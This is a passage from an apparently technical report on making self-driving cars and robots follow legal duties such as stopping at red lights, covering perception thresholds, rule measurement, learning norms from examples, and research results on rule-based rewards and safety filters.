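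The best-known case involving red lights concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stay stopped at a red light, stop fully, or detect and display the signal correctly. It also lists six crashes after a car entered a junction on red. In some of them, the car seems to have stopped properly and then set off. The software may have lost track of the signal, or it may have identified the colour correctly and the planner moved the car anyway. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA accordingly asks about the system's ability to "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals. These are allegations from the start of an investigation, and they don't give a failure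 rate.

Some newer systems leave the grounding to a general-purpose network. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes images and text, extracts the predicates from the picture. Its instructions define each predicate and rule out impossible combinations, such as a road surface with two incompatible labels. This catches contradictory answers but not consistent errors, such as reporting a green light when the light is red.

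### Acting on a fact that may be false

A safety margin works for the cube because its position is measured as a distance. A margin in centimetres cannot help determine whether a light is red or green, or whether a kettle has been released. Perception software can attach a probability to each answer, but defeasible rules need facts that are either true or absent, so someone has to choose how probable an answer must be before it counts as a fact.

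Suppose a taxi is stopped at the line and its software is 90% sure that the light is red. Suppose also that crossing on red has a penalty of 10,000 units, because of the risk of a crash, and waiting on green has a penalty of one unit, for a short delay. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 for crossing and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for waiting, so the taxi should wait.

The same costs give a less obvious answer when the taxi is 99% sure that the light is green. Crossing still has an expected cost of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, against 0.99 for waiting. If p is the probability of red, R the cost of crossing on red and W the cost of waiting on green, crossing is the cheaper choice only when

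p < W / (R + W)

Here the limit is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. A program that acted on whichever colour was likelier would set off at 49%.

The taxi can often reach the limit by taking more camera frames. If each frame gives the right colour 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and red and green were equally likely to begin with, every frame that shows green multiplies the odds that the light is green by nine. Four such frames give odds of 6,561 to 1, just short of the limit, and a fifth raises them to 59,049 to 1. At ten frames a second, five frames take half a second. But low sun can cause the same error in all five frames, and then the fifth adds almost no information to the first. The calculation also requires the network's confidence to match its accuracy, and a network with 90% confidence may be right only 75% of the time.

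Stopping can also be dangerous. If the taxi is approaching at speed with a lorry close behind, braking hard for a light that is actually green might carry a penalty of 500 units, which raises the limit to 500 ÷ 10,500, or 4.8%. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the ranked rules of a rulebook to such situations by comparing how likely each movement is to violate each rule, and how badly. In its example, a car approaches a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk. Slowing down makes it more likely that one of them will step into the road, because they may think the car is giving way. The probabilities therefore depend on how the car moves, so the planner has to work them out separately for each movement it considers.

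The statute makes no allowance for crossing on red once in 10,000 times, and one could object to the limit on that ground. But any robot that relies on a camera runs some risk of this kind whenever it moves, and writing the limit down at least lets a regulator dispute it. The problem hardly arises for the kettle, because the robot can easily stand still and query the shop's system again.

### Which part of the car counts

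Waldner and colleagues' other mismatch lies between the legal conclusion and the constraint on the planner. They call it the *ontological isomorphism gap*, and it exists even when every fact is correct. "The cube must not enter the centre cell" can refer to the middle of the cube or to its whole area. It can apply throughout the cube's path or only where the cube comes to rest. The team rescored the same 400 episodes of the law-following agent under each reading:

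| What must stay out of the cell | Throughout the path | At rest only |
|---|---|---|
| The middle of the cube | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Any part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

So the same movements of the cube were 65.5% or 97.8% lawful, depending on an engineer's choice. Esterle and colleagues had already separated writing a rule in logic from giving its predicates a concrete meaning, and these figures show how much can depend on the second task. However, the figures come from rescoring the same movements. A planner that checked only the middle of the cube would pass closer to the forbidden cell, and with the same perception errors it might do worse than 94.8%.

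The British red-light rule has the same gap, because *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* does not specify which part of a vehicle must stay behind the stop line. *Traffic signs and signals* (Oldridge, 1974) reports that the court in *Ryan v Smith* (1967), applying similar wording in the 1964 regulations, held that the prohibition covers any part of a vehicle. A driver who is partly over the line when the light turns red may not drive any further. *traffic lights and signs*, an undated guide to motoring law, still gives the "any part" reading.

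American rules use other measures. According to AllLaw's *Traffic Tickets for Running a Red Light*, some states let a driver continue if the front wheels pass the line before the light turns red. Under the Delaware Administrative Code's *Violation Criteria*, a red-light camera violation requires that the front of the vehicle be behind the line when the light turns red and that the vehicle then continue into the intersection.

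The car in these examples is 4.5 m long, and its front axle is 0.9 m behind the front bumper. In the first two cases below, it crosses the line at 10 m/s and the light turns red shortly after the bumper has passed. In the last case, it brakes for a red light and stops with its bumper 0.5 m over the line, short of the intersection.

| Measure | Red 0.05 s after the bumper passes | Red 0.2 s after the bumper passes | Stops 0.5 m over |
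|---|---|---|---|
| Front bumper | no breach | no breach | breach |
| Front axle | breach | no breach | no breach |
| Any part of the car | breach | breach | breach |
| Delaware camera | no violation | no violation | no violation |

*Ryan v Smith* also shows a fault in the formula G(cross → ¬red), where cross is true only for an instant. To match the ruling, cross must stay true for as long as any part of the moving car is passing over the line.

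That makes the amber light harder to handle. At 50 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking as before, a car needs about 46 m to stop and covers 41.7 m during three seconds of amber. If its rear bumper must also clear the line before red, the car has to be within 37.2 m of the line when the amber appears, and the stretch of road from which it can neither stop nor get across grows from 4.4 m to 8.9 m. The highest approach speed without such a stretch falls from 12 m/s to 9 m/s. On these figures, a vehicle longer than 6 m has such a stretch at every speed. Oldridge objected to the ruling on similar grounds in 1974, arguing that narrow crossroads would jam if every articulated lorry stopped because the last few feet of its trailer were still behind the light. A robot lorry with the strict predicate would stay where it was, whereas a human driver ignores the ruling and clears the junction.

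The measure should come from the duty to stop at the line, even though the enforcement rules are more precise. Illinois General Assembly's *Automated traffic law enforcement system* bars camera tickets for a car that stops past the line without entering the intersection, unless pedestrians or cyclists are present. Many camera programmes also allow a grace period, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety explains in *Red light running*. But the Illinois provision refers to the line as the point "where a driver is required to stop". A robot built to the camera rule would stop on crosswalks whenever they looked empty, and would break its duty each time. For stopping, the strictest measure has little downside. The taxi keeps its front bumper behind the line, and if it can misjudge its position by 30 cm, it aims at least 30 cm short.

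At the shop door, the predicate leaves(i) also needs a measurable definition. If it becomes true when the middle of an 80 cm robot passes the threshold, a kettle in a basket at the front is already about 40 cm outside. If it becomes true when any part of the robot passes, a robot that pushes the door open is in breach while still opening it. The engineer can avoid both problems by drawing a line a metre inside the door and having the robot stop there until the shop's system confirms the release. However, goods displayed on the pavement never pass through the door, so leaves(i) never becomes true for them and the formula permits the robot to take them. The boundary for these goods has to run around the display.

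### What a log can settle

Waldner and colleagues' system records each legal decision with the rule applied, the facts behind it and the verdict. Comparing this record with the simulator's true positions shows which step failed. For the law-following agent, the centre-cell prohibition was in force at 841 steps, and the cube was actually outside the cell at 766 of them (91.1%). The agent obeyed the duty to stop moving at all 1,311 steps where it was in force. The comparison also revealed the 68 false repair duties, which would not have shown up in a compliance score alone.

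On a street, no simulator provides the true state of the scene, so an investigator needs an independent recording. In Austin, the school bus's own cameras showed its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the recorded exchange between the car and a remote assistant showed what the car had asked and what answer it received. Without the record of that exchange, the same footage would have been consistent with a camera that missed the signals, a missing rule or a planner that failed to apply the rule.

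If the camera fails to detect a red light, no rule about red lights applies, so a log of only the rules that applied won't record the failure. The log therefore also has to include the predicates the program evaluated as false or unknown, with their probabilities, and enough of the raw images for someone to check those evaluations.

It should also include the measure. Waldner and colleagues want each rule to come with the concrete test its drafters had in mind, so that anyone can see whether an engineer has changed it. Few traffic laws include such a test today, but a manufacturer could record that its cars test the position of the front bumper, with a 30 cm margin and a 0.01% limit on the probability that the light is red. An officer who finds the car stopped across the line could then tell whether it had failed the manufacturer's test or passed a test that the law does not accept.

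## Learning lawful behaviour from examples

Apart from the robot that learned who owned which blocks, every method described so far needs someone to write the duty down. *Imitation learning* instead trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. An engineer can train a policy on recordings of thousands of drivers at traffic lights without defining "red" or "cross".

The basic form is *behaviour cloning*. Each recorded moment i pairs what the driver could see, oᵢ, with what the driver did, aᵢ. The policy π has a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. Training changes them to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far the policy's actions are from the driver's:

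L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

N is the number of recorded moments. The loss is zero if the policy does exactly what the driver did at each one. The formula has no term for whether those actions were legal.

Suppose nine drivers in ten stop at a red light, the tenth rolls through at 5 m/s, and the policy observes nothing that distinguishes them. To minimise average squared error, the policy chooses the mean speed, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 m/s, and creeps over the line, although no driver did that. Systems that predict several possible movements, with a probability for each, avoid this averaging. But if they copied the drivers' proportions, they would run one red light in ten.

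Rare moments also have little effect on an average. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found hard braking in only about 1.5% of the frames in their driving data for *RedLight-VLA*. If a policy became a metre less accurate on every hard-braking frame but 2 cm more accurate on all the others, its average distance error would still fall, because 0.985 × 2 cm is more than 0.015 × 100 cm.

### Copying the wrong cue

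A cloned policy can also learn to predict the right actions from the wrong cue, so giving it more information can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy can reach a low loss by braking when the indicator is on, but on the road it may never start braking, because the indicator comes on only after the car has braked. In the version in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a better policy relies on the view of the pedestrian in front of the car.

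Traffic lights are easy to miss because they fill only a few pixels of the image. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) compared three imitation methods in simulated dense traffic. The resulting policies passed junctions on green in 30.6%, 42.1% and 66.3% of cases, so even the best of these older policies crossed without a green light in about a third of cases.

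### Why examples leave the duty open

Suppose that in a set of recordings, every red light also has a stopped car ahead, and every green light has a clear lane. The drivers stop in the first situation and go in the second. At least four rules fit everything they did:

| Situation | Stop at red | Stop behind cars | Stop for either | Stop only for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, stopped car ahead (recorded) | stop | stop | stop | stop |
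| Green, clear lane (recorded) | go | go | go | go |
| Red, clear lane | stop | go | stop | go |
| Green, stopped car ahead | go | stop | stop | go |

The engineer needs recordings of two new situations, because even a million more of the first two would not help. In one, a driver waits at a red light with no car in front, which rules out "stop behind cars" and "stop only for both". In the other, a driver waits behind a stopped car at a green light, which rules out "stop at red" as the whole rule. The remaining rule is "stop for either", which is what a taxi needs.

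The problem grows quickly with the number of facts that might matter. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine into 1,024 situations. If the recordings cover 1,000 of them, a rule could give either answer in each of the other 24, so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, rules fit the data. Training usually produces one of the simpler rules, but the simplest rule for a network may be the one about the large object in front of the car.

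A program can search for the separating examples itself. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe one that keeps every temporal-logic formula, up to a set size, that fits a teacher's answers so far. It picks two of these formulas and constructs a sequence of events on which they disagree, and the teacher judges whether the sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. When the program presents a sequence of two pickups followed by a delivery, the teacher rejects it, which eliminates a looser formula requiring only that a delivery come eventually.

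The program found all 36 formulas in its tests when it compared every candidate, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in simulated environments that restricted the sequences. But the teacher was a program that had the correct formula and made no mistakes, whereas a lawyer answering questions about junctions would be slower and less consistent. The learner also had the formula's approximate length.

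The restricted environments also carry a risk, because the program treats two formulas as equivalent if nothing that can happen in the environment distinguishes them. In a simulator where a car is always waiting at every red light, the program would accept "stop behind cars" as a correct statement of the duty to stop at red lights.

Random testing is a weaker check. By Roy and Huang's bound, a rule that is wrong in more than 1% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent random tests. But if red lights with an empty lane make up 0.5% of cases, a rule that fails only on those has about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of passing all 300.

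### Inferring what lies behind the behaviour

Several methods use examples to work out a reason for the behaviour, which a planner can then apply elsewhere. They differ in what they need to know beforehand:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | observations and actions | a policy | the actions are worth copying |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | behaviour and a list of things that might matter | a reward | people act almost optimally for that reward |
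| Constraint inference | behaviour and a known goal | forbidden states or actions | people pursue the goal as well as the constraints allow |
| Formula learning | sequences of events, often labelled good or bad | a temporal-logic formula | the available predicates can express the duty |
| Norm inference | the behaviour of several people and a list of candidate norms | a probability for each norm | people share norms and mostly comply |

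Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Engineers can compute that reward from written rules or use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer it from observed behaviour. Suppose a driver loses one point for each second of waiting and w points for crossing on red. A driver who waits 40 seconds at an empty junction shows that w is at least 40, but 41 and 4,000 fit equally well. If the program estimates w at 60, its robot will run any red light that would delay it by more than a minute, even though the law prohibits this however long the wait.

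In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) point out two further weaknesses. Without additional information, the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from those that benefit the community. It also cannot detect that a norm applies only to some people, so a program that observed a classroom would classify the teacher as breaking the students' rules.

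*Constraint inference*, the subject of *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), looks for things that people avoid even when doing so makes their goal harder to reach. This suits prohibitions better because it rules out an area or action entirely instead of assigning it a penalty. However, the program needs the correct goal. If a driver takes a detour to pass a bakery and the program is using the fastest route as her goal, it may infer that the direct street is closed to traffic.

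A lawyer can inspect a learned formula more easily than a reward. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes learning such formulas from examples of good behaviour and possibly also bad. The bad examples matter a great deal because a formula that permits everything fits any set of good examples, and so does one that forbids everything not in the recordings. The recordings can also be wrong, for instance if the camera misread a signal, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) deals with that case.

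Comparing the demonstrations with behaviour from people who were not following the rule can help screen out accidental patterns. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) does this for arrangements of objects. It first finds patterns that hold in every demonstration, then estimates how often each would occur unintentionally. If a pattern appears in 80% of ordinary arrangements, finding it in ten demonstrations out of ten is weak evidence, since that would happen by chance about 11% of the time. For traffic law, the comparison is hard to obtain because nobody has recordings of a city whose drivers don't know the traffic rules.

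### A learner that missed the duty to pay

In norm inference, the learner infers the duty itself. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) explains that treating norms as shared lets a learner combine observations of many people, whereas one person's desires reveal little about another's. The learner updates its belief with Bayes' rule, which Tan and colleagues used to infer ownership.

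Suppose a learner is initially 5% sure that drivers must stop at red. It sees a driver wait at a red light on an empty road, which is four times as likely if the duty exists, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19. After three such drivers the odds are 64:19, a probability of 77%, and after five the learner is 98% sure. But if every driver has a stopped car ahead, waiting is almost equally likely with or without the duty, so the learner's belief hardly changes however many drivers it watches.

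In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested this approach in a simulated world where agents gather apples and clean a river. The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. Each prohibition consisted of an action and a forbidden effect. Each obligation had a condition that triggered it, a result that fulfilled it and a time limit. For example, an agent might have to pay, within 30 steps, the agent who cleans the river.

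The learner picked up most of the five real norms quickly, but it assigned a probability of only 40% to the duty to pay. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed to pay in time. The learner counted these failures as evidence that there was no such duty. A robot in a shop could make the same mistake after watching customers struggle with a broken card terminal.

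By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real. Some of the false ones were variants of real norms with a different threshold. Others came from coincidence, such as a rule that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, which it learned because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) had already reported many false obligations when its program was given only a few runs. On a robot, each false duty can block a lawful route or conflict with a real duty.

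### What recordings leave out

Some duties leave almost no trace in recordings because, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz note, there is usually nothing to see when people comply with a prohibition. A customer who leaves a kettle on the shelf because she has not paid for it looks the same as a customer who does not want one. Disapproval is more revealing, but someone has to break the rule first, so people rarely express it where nearly everyone complies.

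Behaviour can also be common without being required. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue at the ice-cream stand and then eat ice cream, but only the queueing follows a norm. One clue that it is a norm is that queueing takes up each person's time and benefits the others. Stopping at a red light on an empty road fits this pattern well. Paying for a kettle does too, if the learner can see the payment.

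Recordings of human driving contain plenty of unlawful behaviour, such as lane changes that Esterle and colleagues found were too close to the car behind. A policy that copied those drivers perfectly would cut in just as often. Filtering out the breaches requires a program that can recognise them, and therefore a written version of the duty.

Duties that follow a breach are even harder to learn from examples. Few recordings show a driver who has stopped in the middle of a junction on red and then clears it properly, and most of those begin with a mistake that the policy should not copy. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* leaves such contrary-to-duty obligations out of its method. A simulator can stage these situations, but someone must first decide what the lawful recovery is.

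### Training on trajectories that passed a check

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of how much lawful examples can improve learned compliance with traffic signs. It has executable rules for 34 signs, each with a program that detects violations. The signs are placed on road layouts from real maps of Moscow, in 29 types of scenario such as giving way at a roundabout, keeping to a speed limit or avoiding a one-way street. The 23,200 training scenes and 5,800 test scenes use separate maps.

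The team designed each scene so that a car could not easily comply by accident. In the routing scenes, for example, the shortest route to the destination is prohibited. At junctions, a line of cars on the main road sets off just as the test vehicle approaches. The test is *closed-loop*, meaning the planner's actions affect what happens next.

A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Eight standard planners passed 2.9% to 9.0% of scenes, averaged over the scenario types. They included simple rule-based car-following programs and policies trained by imitation and reinforcement learning.

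The researchers then gave each planner explicit constraints for the sign in question, such as braking hard before a stop line. They ran the constrained planners on the training scenes and kept up to two successful runs per scene, favouring fast and comfortable ones. They used most of the resulting 36,828 trajectories to fine-tune PlanT-2, a planner originally trained by imitation, and the rest for validation.

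| Planner | Reached the destination | Obeyed the sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 73.7% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, original | 56.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with explicit constraints | 81.3% | 80.0% |

Among the standard planners, CaRL had the highest arrival rate but the worst record when compliance with signs was counted, so safe arrival is a poor measure of compliance. The constrained version of CaRL still did better than the fine-tuned planner, but it received the applicable rule directly.

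The team supplied PlanT-2 with lawful examples and also extended its network to take in each sign's type and posted value. Both changes contributed to the improvement, and the headline figures do not separate their effects. Without the sign information, a planner could hardly have obeyed a speed limit except by luck.

To test whether the fine-tuned planner used the signs, the team hid what kind of sign each one was in 580 of the test scenes, leaving it as an anonymous object. The share of scenes in which the planner both obeyed the sign and arrived fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. The red-light recordings lacked examples like these, in which only the cue that should matter changes. Some of the fall may be due to the unfamiliar input, but it would have been much smaller if the planner had merely become more cautious. Compliance did not change for the crosswalk sign, probably because road markings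 and pedestrians gave the planner enough information.

Most of the remaining failures were in navigation. Across all the test scenes, the fine-tuned planner violated the sign in 3.4% and obeyed it without reaching its destination in 24.7%. A car that crashes before it reaches a forbidden turning counts as compliant, so the 96.6% compliance rate overstates the planner's performance, and the combined score is the better measure. For one sign, compliance was 100% even though the car collided with something in 37.5% of the scenes.

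Smirnova and colleagues based the rules on Russian traffic law and then looked for signs, or combinations of signs and markings, with the same meaning elsewhere:

| Country | Signs with an equivalent |
|---|---|
| Turkey | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 97% |
| Italy | 94% |
| Germany | 91% |
| China | 91% |
| France | 84% |

The comparison suggests that much of the rule code could be reused in several countries whose signs have different pictures. The team did not run the planner on roads or traffic from those countries, so the comparison does not show that it would comply there.

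The benchmark covers only duties posted on signs and leaves out traffic lights. Each scene targets only one rule, and the planner receives the signs as data, so it cannot misread them. The same checkers selected the training runs and scored the tests. If a checker is wrong about a sign, the fine-tuned planner will learn the error and score highly for it.

### Teaching a policy to identify the red light

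Sudhakar and colleagues worked directly on traffic lights, using recordings of real driving. Their policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes images and text and outputs actions, here the car's path over the next few seconds. They changed the training in two ways.

The first change gives more weight to frames in which the driver is about to brake or set off. Each frame gets a weight wᵢ between 1 and 15, and the loss becomes a weighted average, Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the error on frame i. If hard-braking frames make up 1.5% of the data and get a weight of 10, while all other frames get a weight of 1, the hard-braking frames' share of the total weight rises to about 13%.

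The second change makes the network also predict whether a traffic light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the stop line is. The car's existing perception software provides the correct answers, so nobody has to label the images. The extra task pushes the network to represent the light internally, where the part that plans the path can use it.

| Training | Overshoots at red | False stops at green | Speed error at the stop line |
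|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| With signal outputs | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| With signal outputs and extra weight | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

Overshoots fell by about one in 15, and the signal outputs alone account for the whole fall. The policy also stopped more often at green lights. The researchers give no margins of error and did not report these measures for the extra weight alone, so a difference of half a percentage point is weak evidence. Path prediction accuracy improved by about 10% both near traffic lights and away from them, which suggests that much of the benefit was better driving in general.

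The signal output matched the perception software on colour 93.7% of the time, but that software may itself be wrong. The agreement also does not establish that the policy brakes *because* the network has identified a red light.

### Scores against recordings

These tests compared predicted paths with the recorded driver's actual path. An overshoot, for example, is a prediction that crosses the stop line when the driver stayed behind it. If the driver ran the red light, the tests don't count an overshoot when the policy runs it too.

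Average distance from the recorded path, the usual measure of accuracy, has the same weakness even when the driver obeys the law. Suppose the driver stops 0.3 m behind the line. One policy stops 0.9 m behind the line, 0.6 m from the driver's position. Another breaks the law by stopping 0.2 m past the line, but it scores better because it is only 0.5 m from the driver's position.

Comparing a policy with recordings also does not test how it handles the consequences of its own mistakes. If it brakes slightly late, the next frame still shows the view from where the human driver was, so the test cannot show whether the policy would recover or roll into the junction. Sudhakar and colleagues therefore say that their measures do not replace closed-loop tests. The better test of legality is to let the policy drive in a simulator and check its driving against a rule such as G(cross → ¬red), whatever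 a human driver did there.

### Asking people for their rules

Researchers can also collect norms by asking people directly. For *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 online participants pictures of places such as a library, a restaurant and a beach. Each participant had a minute per picture to list either what people are supposed to do there or what they are not allowed to do. The team took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places.

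Of the 80 things people were supposed to do, 70 (87.5%) appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46%). A robot therefore needs to recognise where it is before it can select the right rules. For example, carrying a borrowed book out of a library without paying is lawful, but carrying a book out of a bookshop without paying may not be.

In a second study, 100 people judged ready-made lists. They almost unanimously recognised the prescriptions that belonged to a place, but they also accepted about half of those from other places. The way researchers ask therefore affects how many rules they collect. People also found prohibitions harder to recognise, which is a problem for a robot that needs to know what it must not take.

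The researchers proposed giving a robot norms collected this way, then improving them through a *norm-learning game*. The robot proposes a plan in text or virtual reality, and people tell it when it has misidentified the place, missed a rule or given a rule too little importance. This lets it learn what is prohibited from mistakes that harm nobody. The 2020 paper described the game, but the researchers had not yet fully tested it.

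For legal duties, such surveys are most useful where the law refers to ordinary standards, such as Florida's ban on unreasonable interference with pedestrians. They are less suitable for duties such as stopping at red lights and paying. Malle and colleagues count something as a norm only if enough people follow it and demand it of each other, whereas a speed limit still applies on a road where almost everyone exceeds it.

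## Using written rules to train and restrain learned behaviour

Many duties are already written down, so a learner does not have to discover them from recordings or surveys. Engineers can build a written rule into the reward when they train a policy, or run it in the vehicle as a filter that blocks some of the actions the policy proposes.

### The same rule in two places

Suppose a taxi's policy learns in a simulator, where a program checks G(cross → ¬red) at every step and subtracts 50 points whenever the taxi crosses on red. At first the policy runs red lights, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to the penalty less likely. After enough attempts, the taxi brakes at red lights. The finished car can run the trained network without the checker.

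Training of this kind raises the average reward but doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will obey the law at any particular junction. If temporary signals at roadworks appear in one simulated drive in 100,000, running all of them lowers the average reward by only 0.0005 points per drive, so training does very little to teach the policy about them. A change in the law also requires retraining.

A filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action before the car carries it out. Suppose the taxi is 40 m from the stop line at a red light, is travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), can brake at 3 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. It needs 32.2 m to stop. The filter must block any action after which the taxi could no longer stop before the line. If it looked only one step ahead, it would not intervene until the line was less than 2.8 m away. The taxi may hold its speed for two steps,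 which leaves 34.4 m. A third step would leave 31.7 m, so the filter removes that option and the taxi has to brake.

The filter will keep the taxi from crossing on red, however poor the taxi's training was, if the taxi could still stop when the light changed and the filter's facts and predictions are right. Those conditions are demanding, and the planner that Waldner and colleagues built for their cube, which was a filter of this kind, lost about 28 percentage points of compliance when its facts were false.

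### Scoring actions against the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues put written rules into the reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They first trained a small vision-language-action model on about 20,000 images to copy the throttle and steering of an automated driver in CARLA, a driving simulator.

They then wrote three checks in first-order logic, which states rules about objects and their properties:

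- *Safe speed* takes the lowest of four limits, set by the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility.
- *Following distance* multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle.
- *Yielding* requires the car to start slowing down for people at certain crossings, or at a side road it is turning into.

The yielding check covers red lights only when a pedestrian is at the crossing. A car that ran a red light at an empty junction would pass all three checks.

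For each image, a separate vision-language model, which the training leaves unchanged, reads off predicates such as an icy road or a waiting pedestrian. The program draws four candidate actions from around the policy's own choice and uses a simple model of the car's motion to project each one a short way ahead. A rule scores +1 if the candidate satisfies it, −1 if the candidate violates it and 0 if it does not apply. The reward is

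R = (average score of the rules that apply) + 0.05 × (share of them satisfied) − (distance from the expert's action)²

Suppose a pedestrian is on a zebra crossing, the car is within the safe speed and the road ahead is otherwise clear, so two rules apply. The expert drives on with the throttle at 0.6. A candidate that copies the expert satisfies one rule and violates the other, and scores 0 + 0.025 − 0 = 0.025. A candidate that closes the throttle satisfies both and scores 1 + 0.05 − 0.36 = 0.69. Training makes the higher-scoring candidates in each group more likely, so the policy moves away from the expert's behaviour in this case.

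Averaging the rule scores makes yielding count for less when other rules also apply. When yielding is the only rule that applies, turning a violation into compliance adds 2.05 points. When the speed and following-distance rules also apply, it adds 0.68, while going from full throttle to none loses a full point if the expert kept the throttle open. If only releasing the throttle completely counts as yielding, the policy scores higher by driving on, because its correct speed and following distance partly offset its failure to yield to the pedestrian.

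The team compared three versions of the training algorithm. The table shows the best version's results on about 3,600 images that were not used to train the policy. The following-distance figures are converted from the paper's average scores.

| Check | After copying the expert | After training with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
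| Yielding to pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87.3% | 89.9% |

The icy-road result is the best argument for the method. The expert did not always slow down enough for ice, so copying the expert more closely could not have fixed the fault, but the written rule did. Following distance improved little, probably because it also depends on what the car in front does next.

### What the pass rate leaves out

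Before the rule training, the policy passed 92.9% of checks but never yielded. Only a small part of the test called for yielding, so failing all of it barely lowered the overall rate. A strict definition may partly explain the failure, since a car counts as yielding only if the proposed action starts the required deceleration.

The same program calculated the training rewards and the test scores. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, the yielding rule does not apply, and the policy receives no penalty for driving on in either training or testing. The motion model also leaves out tyre slip, so a 100% score on ice shows that the car kept to the speed the team had set for ice, but not that it could have stopped.

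All three checks are easier to pass at low speed, and the reward does not measure the car's progress. When driving straight, the best version braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in 4% instead of about 10%. Some of that braking was presumably for pedestrians, but only the penalty for departing from the expert discourages braking at an empty crossing.

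The test was also offline, so the policy only predicted its next five actions from each recorded scene. A closed-loop test would show whether the extra braking leaves the car stuck in traffic, and Dagda and colleagues list one as future work.

They also retrained the best version with one rule removed at a time, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. Their figures only partly support this. Yielding violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the yielding rule, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. Slowing down to follow one rule seems to make it easier to follow the others.

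### A red-light reward that lowered the score

In *DriveZero* (2026), a driving team at the Chinese car maker Xiaomi tested a reward for the red-light duty itself. The driving policy learned by trial and error in simulated worlds built from recorded traffic. It received the positions of other road users and the road layout as data, so it did not have to recognise anything in camera images.

The team first gave the policy the colour of each signal, without rewarding it for obeying the signals. Its scores rose in all six benchmark tests, by 0.3 to 1.9 points out of 100. The team did penalise collisions, so the policy presumably learned that a red light often means crossing traffic.

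The team then added a red-light objective to the training. The benchmark runs each of three sets of scenes twice, once with other vehicles following their recorded paths and once with those vehicles reacting to the car.

| Measure | Signal colour only | With red-light reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light violations | 3.88% | 2.03% |
| Validation set, recorded traffic | 94.29 | 93.08 |
| Validation set, reactive traffic | 93.19 | 91.35 |
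| Hard set, recorded traffic | 84.85 | 81.71 |
| Hard set, reactive traffic | 85.65 | 82.96 |
| Random set, recorded traffic | 93.79 | 92.36 |
| Random set, reactive traffic | 93.09 | 91.79 |

The violation rate counts only scenes in which the recorded human driver obeyed the signal. The reward nearly halved that rate, but the policy still ran a red light in about one scene in 49. A filter using the same signal data could have blocked many of those crossings when the car still had room to stop.

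The size of the fall in the scores is uncertain. The policy that received signal colours in the first experiment appears to have had the same design as the baseline in the second, yet it scored 3.5 points higher on the hard set with recorded traffic, a gap larger than any of the falls in the table. The drop in all six scores is better evidence of a real decline in performance than any single drop.

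The benchmark measures progress, safety, comfort and some kinds of compliance, but not red-light violations. A policy therefore gains nothing directly by stopping at a red light, and can lose points for slower progress. Xiaomi trained the policy behind its headline results without the red-light reward. A company that chose between the versions trained with and without that reward by benchmark score alone would choose the one that ran more red lights.

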